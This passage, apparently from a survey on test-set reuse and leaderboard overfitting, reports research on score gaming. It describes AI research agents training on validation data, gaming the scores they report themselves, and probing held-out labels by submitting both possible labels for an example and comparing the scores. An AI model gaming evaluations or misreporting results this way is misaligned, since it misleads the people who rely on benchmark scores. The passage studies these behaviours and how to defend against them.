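The same kind of selection can distort a public leaderboard when only some developers are allowed to hide their weaker results. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

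To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. That margin implies a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

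The bias comes from publishing the same score used to select the variant, not from reusing a fixed set of test questions, since the Arena collects new votes for each variant. Scoring the chosen variant only on a second round of votes would remove the bias.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies with many models on the Arena have an advantage in training, because they receive more of its users' prompts and can train on them. When the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Adding noise to the scores would not prevent this gain, because it comes from the training data.

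### Leaderboards with many criteria

Many current benchmarks report a separate score for each task, and users weight the tasks differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can undo the protection of the Ladder, which reveals new scores only for clear improvements and relies on these being few. With several criteria, a model that is mediocre overall can still be best for someone who cares mainly about one task, so many more submissions count as improvements.

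Allouah and Duchi measure this with frontier capacity, the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria. This capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, d. For a fixed d and a fixed error, the required sample size grows with log k, as it does for a single score. Once d exceeds a constant times log k, the sample size grows with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive queries. Leaderboards that reveal only which model is best have the same problem.

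They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, which sends each question at random to one of two existing models. They then combined the successful routers by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard showed a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. In the other, it showed an overall score only if it set a new record.

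The 90th-percentile error in the leaderboard's best score, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.4 points with task scores and 4.1 points with overall records. The attacker's final router came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% with overall records, but it never came first on fresh questions. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development.

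### Automated research agents

AI agents can now write training code, submit a model, read its score and try again, hundreds or thousands of times. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let agents based on Claude Opus work this way on eight datasets, most of which had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. The agents saw only each model's validation score and made as many as several hundred attempts per task. Scores on a holdout set that the agents never saw rose along with the validation scores, and no overfitting appeared on any dataset.

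The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance "at all costs". Several tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents often trained on the validation data, which would have been impossible if a mechanism had held the data and returned only scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the agents could overfit using scores alone.

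In *cua-speedrun (2026)*, scores alone were enough for a coding agent to overfit. The agent tried to predict a model's result on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them, repeatedly revising its method to reduce the validation error on data from six models. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. For predicting a new model's result, the sample size was six, however many tasks each model had completed, much as the 4,000 examples in the Kaggle competition came from only seven people.

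Experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine learning competitions, found that agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if someone chose their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA_2 (2026)* later gave two explanations for this gap: agents reuse validation data, and they game the scores they report themselves. The gap probably overstates the harm, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test, as in the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues.

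Agents can also attack an exact score directly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems (2026)* describes agents that submit both possible labels for a held-out example and compare the scores to find out which is right. Each comparison reveals one label, so an agent could recover all n labels in about n steps. Noise prevents this because the two scores differ by only 1/n. With 10,000 examples, the difference is 0.01 percentage points, and noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point would hide it almost completely.

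### Why ordinary reuse does little harm

One of several proposed explanations for the mild overfitting in most of these studies is that models make similar mistakes. The majority-vote attack depends on classifiers with independent errors, but real models' errors are much more alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes, the figure would be 62%.

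Similarity tightens the union bound. If two models nearly always succeed and fail together, an accurate score for one makes a large error in the other's score unlikely, so the bound need not count the two separately. Let η be a level of agreement, and let N be the number of representative models needed so that every one of the k models agrees with suitable representatives on at least a share η of the population. For models fixed in advance and η not too close to 1, all the errors are then at most

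max{ √(2·ln(4N/δ)/n), √(32(1 − η)·ln(4k/δ)/n) }

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound guarantees an error of at most one point for about 257,000 models. A numerical version of the similarity bound allows about four times as many.

Similarity between models is a plausible reason for mild overfitting, but its measured effect is too small to explain the results for adaptive developers. A developer who receives exact scores on 50,000 images could choose among 50,001 different second models and about 2.5 billion different third ones. Mania and colleagues can cover 100 million models under the stronger assumption that models err independently on all but a set of easy images, but that is still not enough for three rounds. They prove that similarity helps much more if a small set of representatives covers the whole tree of possible models, but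 they did not measure this for real developers.

Another explanation is that many benchmarks have more than two classes. With m equally likely labels, a random guess is right only once in m attempts, so a score says less about the correct labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that when the analyst knows nothing about the labels, no attack with k queries can exceed the chance level of 1/m by more than order

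max{ √(k·ln(n)/(nm)), k·ln(n)/n }.

As long as the first term is larger, the same amount of overfitting with m classes takes about m times as many queries as the two-class bound suggests. The paper's best practical attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries. On two-class coin-flip data of the same size, the majority-vote attack gains 10 points. The ImageNet attack did best when a good existing model had narrowed the choice for each image to two labels, which removes much of the protection that many classes provide.

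Having many classes cannot be the main reason that test-set reuse causes little overfitting, because two-class problems also show little overfitting. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally applied to two classes, and they showed the same general pattern as the rest. In the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, the inflation on the ten-class MNIST-1D was about as large as on the two-class MRPC and much larger than on the ten-class CIFAR-10.

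People also do not use everything they have learned. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models the analyst's memory as a list of numbers h that each answer a changes by a fixed rule, h_t = ψ_t(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). The next query depends only on this memory. A progressive analyst gradually forgets earlier answers. If two such analysts with different memories receive the same answer, the difference between their memories shrinks to at most λ times its previous size, where λ < 1. For λ = 0.9, an answer from 50 rounds ago retains at most about 0.5% of its original influence.

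If the memory has limited precision, very old answers have no effect at all, and the analyst behaves like one who remembers only the most recent answers. An efficient mechanism can then answer t single queries with an error of order

√(K·ln(t)/n), where K = ln(1/(1 − λ))/ln(1/λ),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. K is about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. A conservative analyst instead forms an opinion early, and each new answer has less influence than the one before. For such analysts the error is of order (K·ln t)^(1/4)/√n, where K now depends on how quickly the influence fades. In both cases the error grows only very slowly with the number of queries.

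The theory covers some common algorithms, including gradient descent in various settings, but none of the studies above estimated λ for Kaggle participants or research agents. The majority-vote attacker is neither progressive nor conservative, because its final query gives all k answers equal weight. An agent that keeps a complete log of its scores can also weight them equally.

Bertran and colleagues tested a more direct explanation, that successful strategies are short. In their experiment, one agent summarised a successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. Its result was within 5% of the original validation result, or better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A union bound over all possible summaries limits how much the reproduced model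 can overfit. In runs that included training on the validation data, fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but 58 of the other 64.

The bound is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token summary, because it counts even meaningless strings of tokens as possible strategies. A second experiment gave much tighter guarantees. The agents saw only whether each model improved on the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder, and their final models were as good as when they saw full scores. For the five classification tasks, with at most 50 queries and seven improvements, the error bound was between about 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual gaps were at most 1.9 points.

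This explanation has the most direct support of the four, at least for agents. It also fits Blum and Hardt's older suggestion that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi's results show that this protection may end when developers follow many task scores, because they then receive far more than one bit per submission.

### Is worst-case protection worth its cost?

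On one reading of the evidence, protection against every possible analyst requires too much noise. To protect 1,000 adaptive queries on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, Smith's rule for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. In Recht and colleagues' comparison, the first and fourth models on the original test were only 0.4 points apart, so the noise would have made their order almost random. The overfitting it would have prevented was too small for the replication to detect. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable at all, and suggest that distribution shift may be the more pressing problem.

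This record may instead reflect how people used to work. The Kaggle participants and ImageNet researchers did not probe individual labels or submit 32,768 random routers. A program told to raise a score may do either if nothing stops it, and Allouah and Duchi point out that the commercial value of language-model rankings gives developers a reason to try. Past rankings held up partly because nobody attacked them, so they are weak evidence of how rankings would hold up against an optimiser that searches thoroughly.

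Both readings fit the data because they concern different situations. With at least several thousand test examples, one overall score and developers who want a good model, the measured inflation is usually around a point or less, and rankings hold. It can be much larger when the effective sample is tiny, when feedback covers many criteria, or when the analyst is looking for weaknesses. Bertran and colleagues gave their aggressive agents the validation data and their score-only agents neutral instructions, so neither experiment shows what an agent would do with thousands of exact scores, no access to the data and instructions to maximise the score.

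Differentially private holdouts have had little visible influence on real evaluations. Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the standard holdout was still widely used in benchmarks, competitions, scientific research and product testing. Kaggle, ImageNet, Chatbot Arena and the language-model benchmarks above publish their scores without privacy noise. Kaggle relies on sample splitting instead, basing its final ranking on the private part of the test set.
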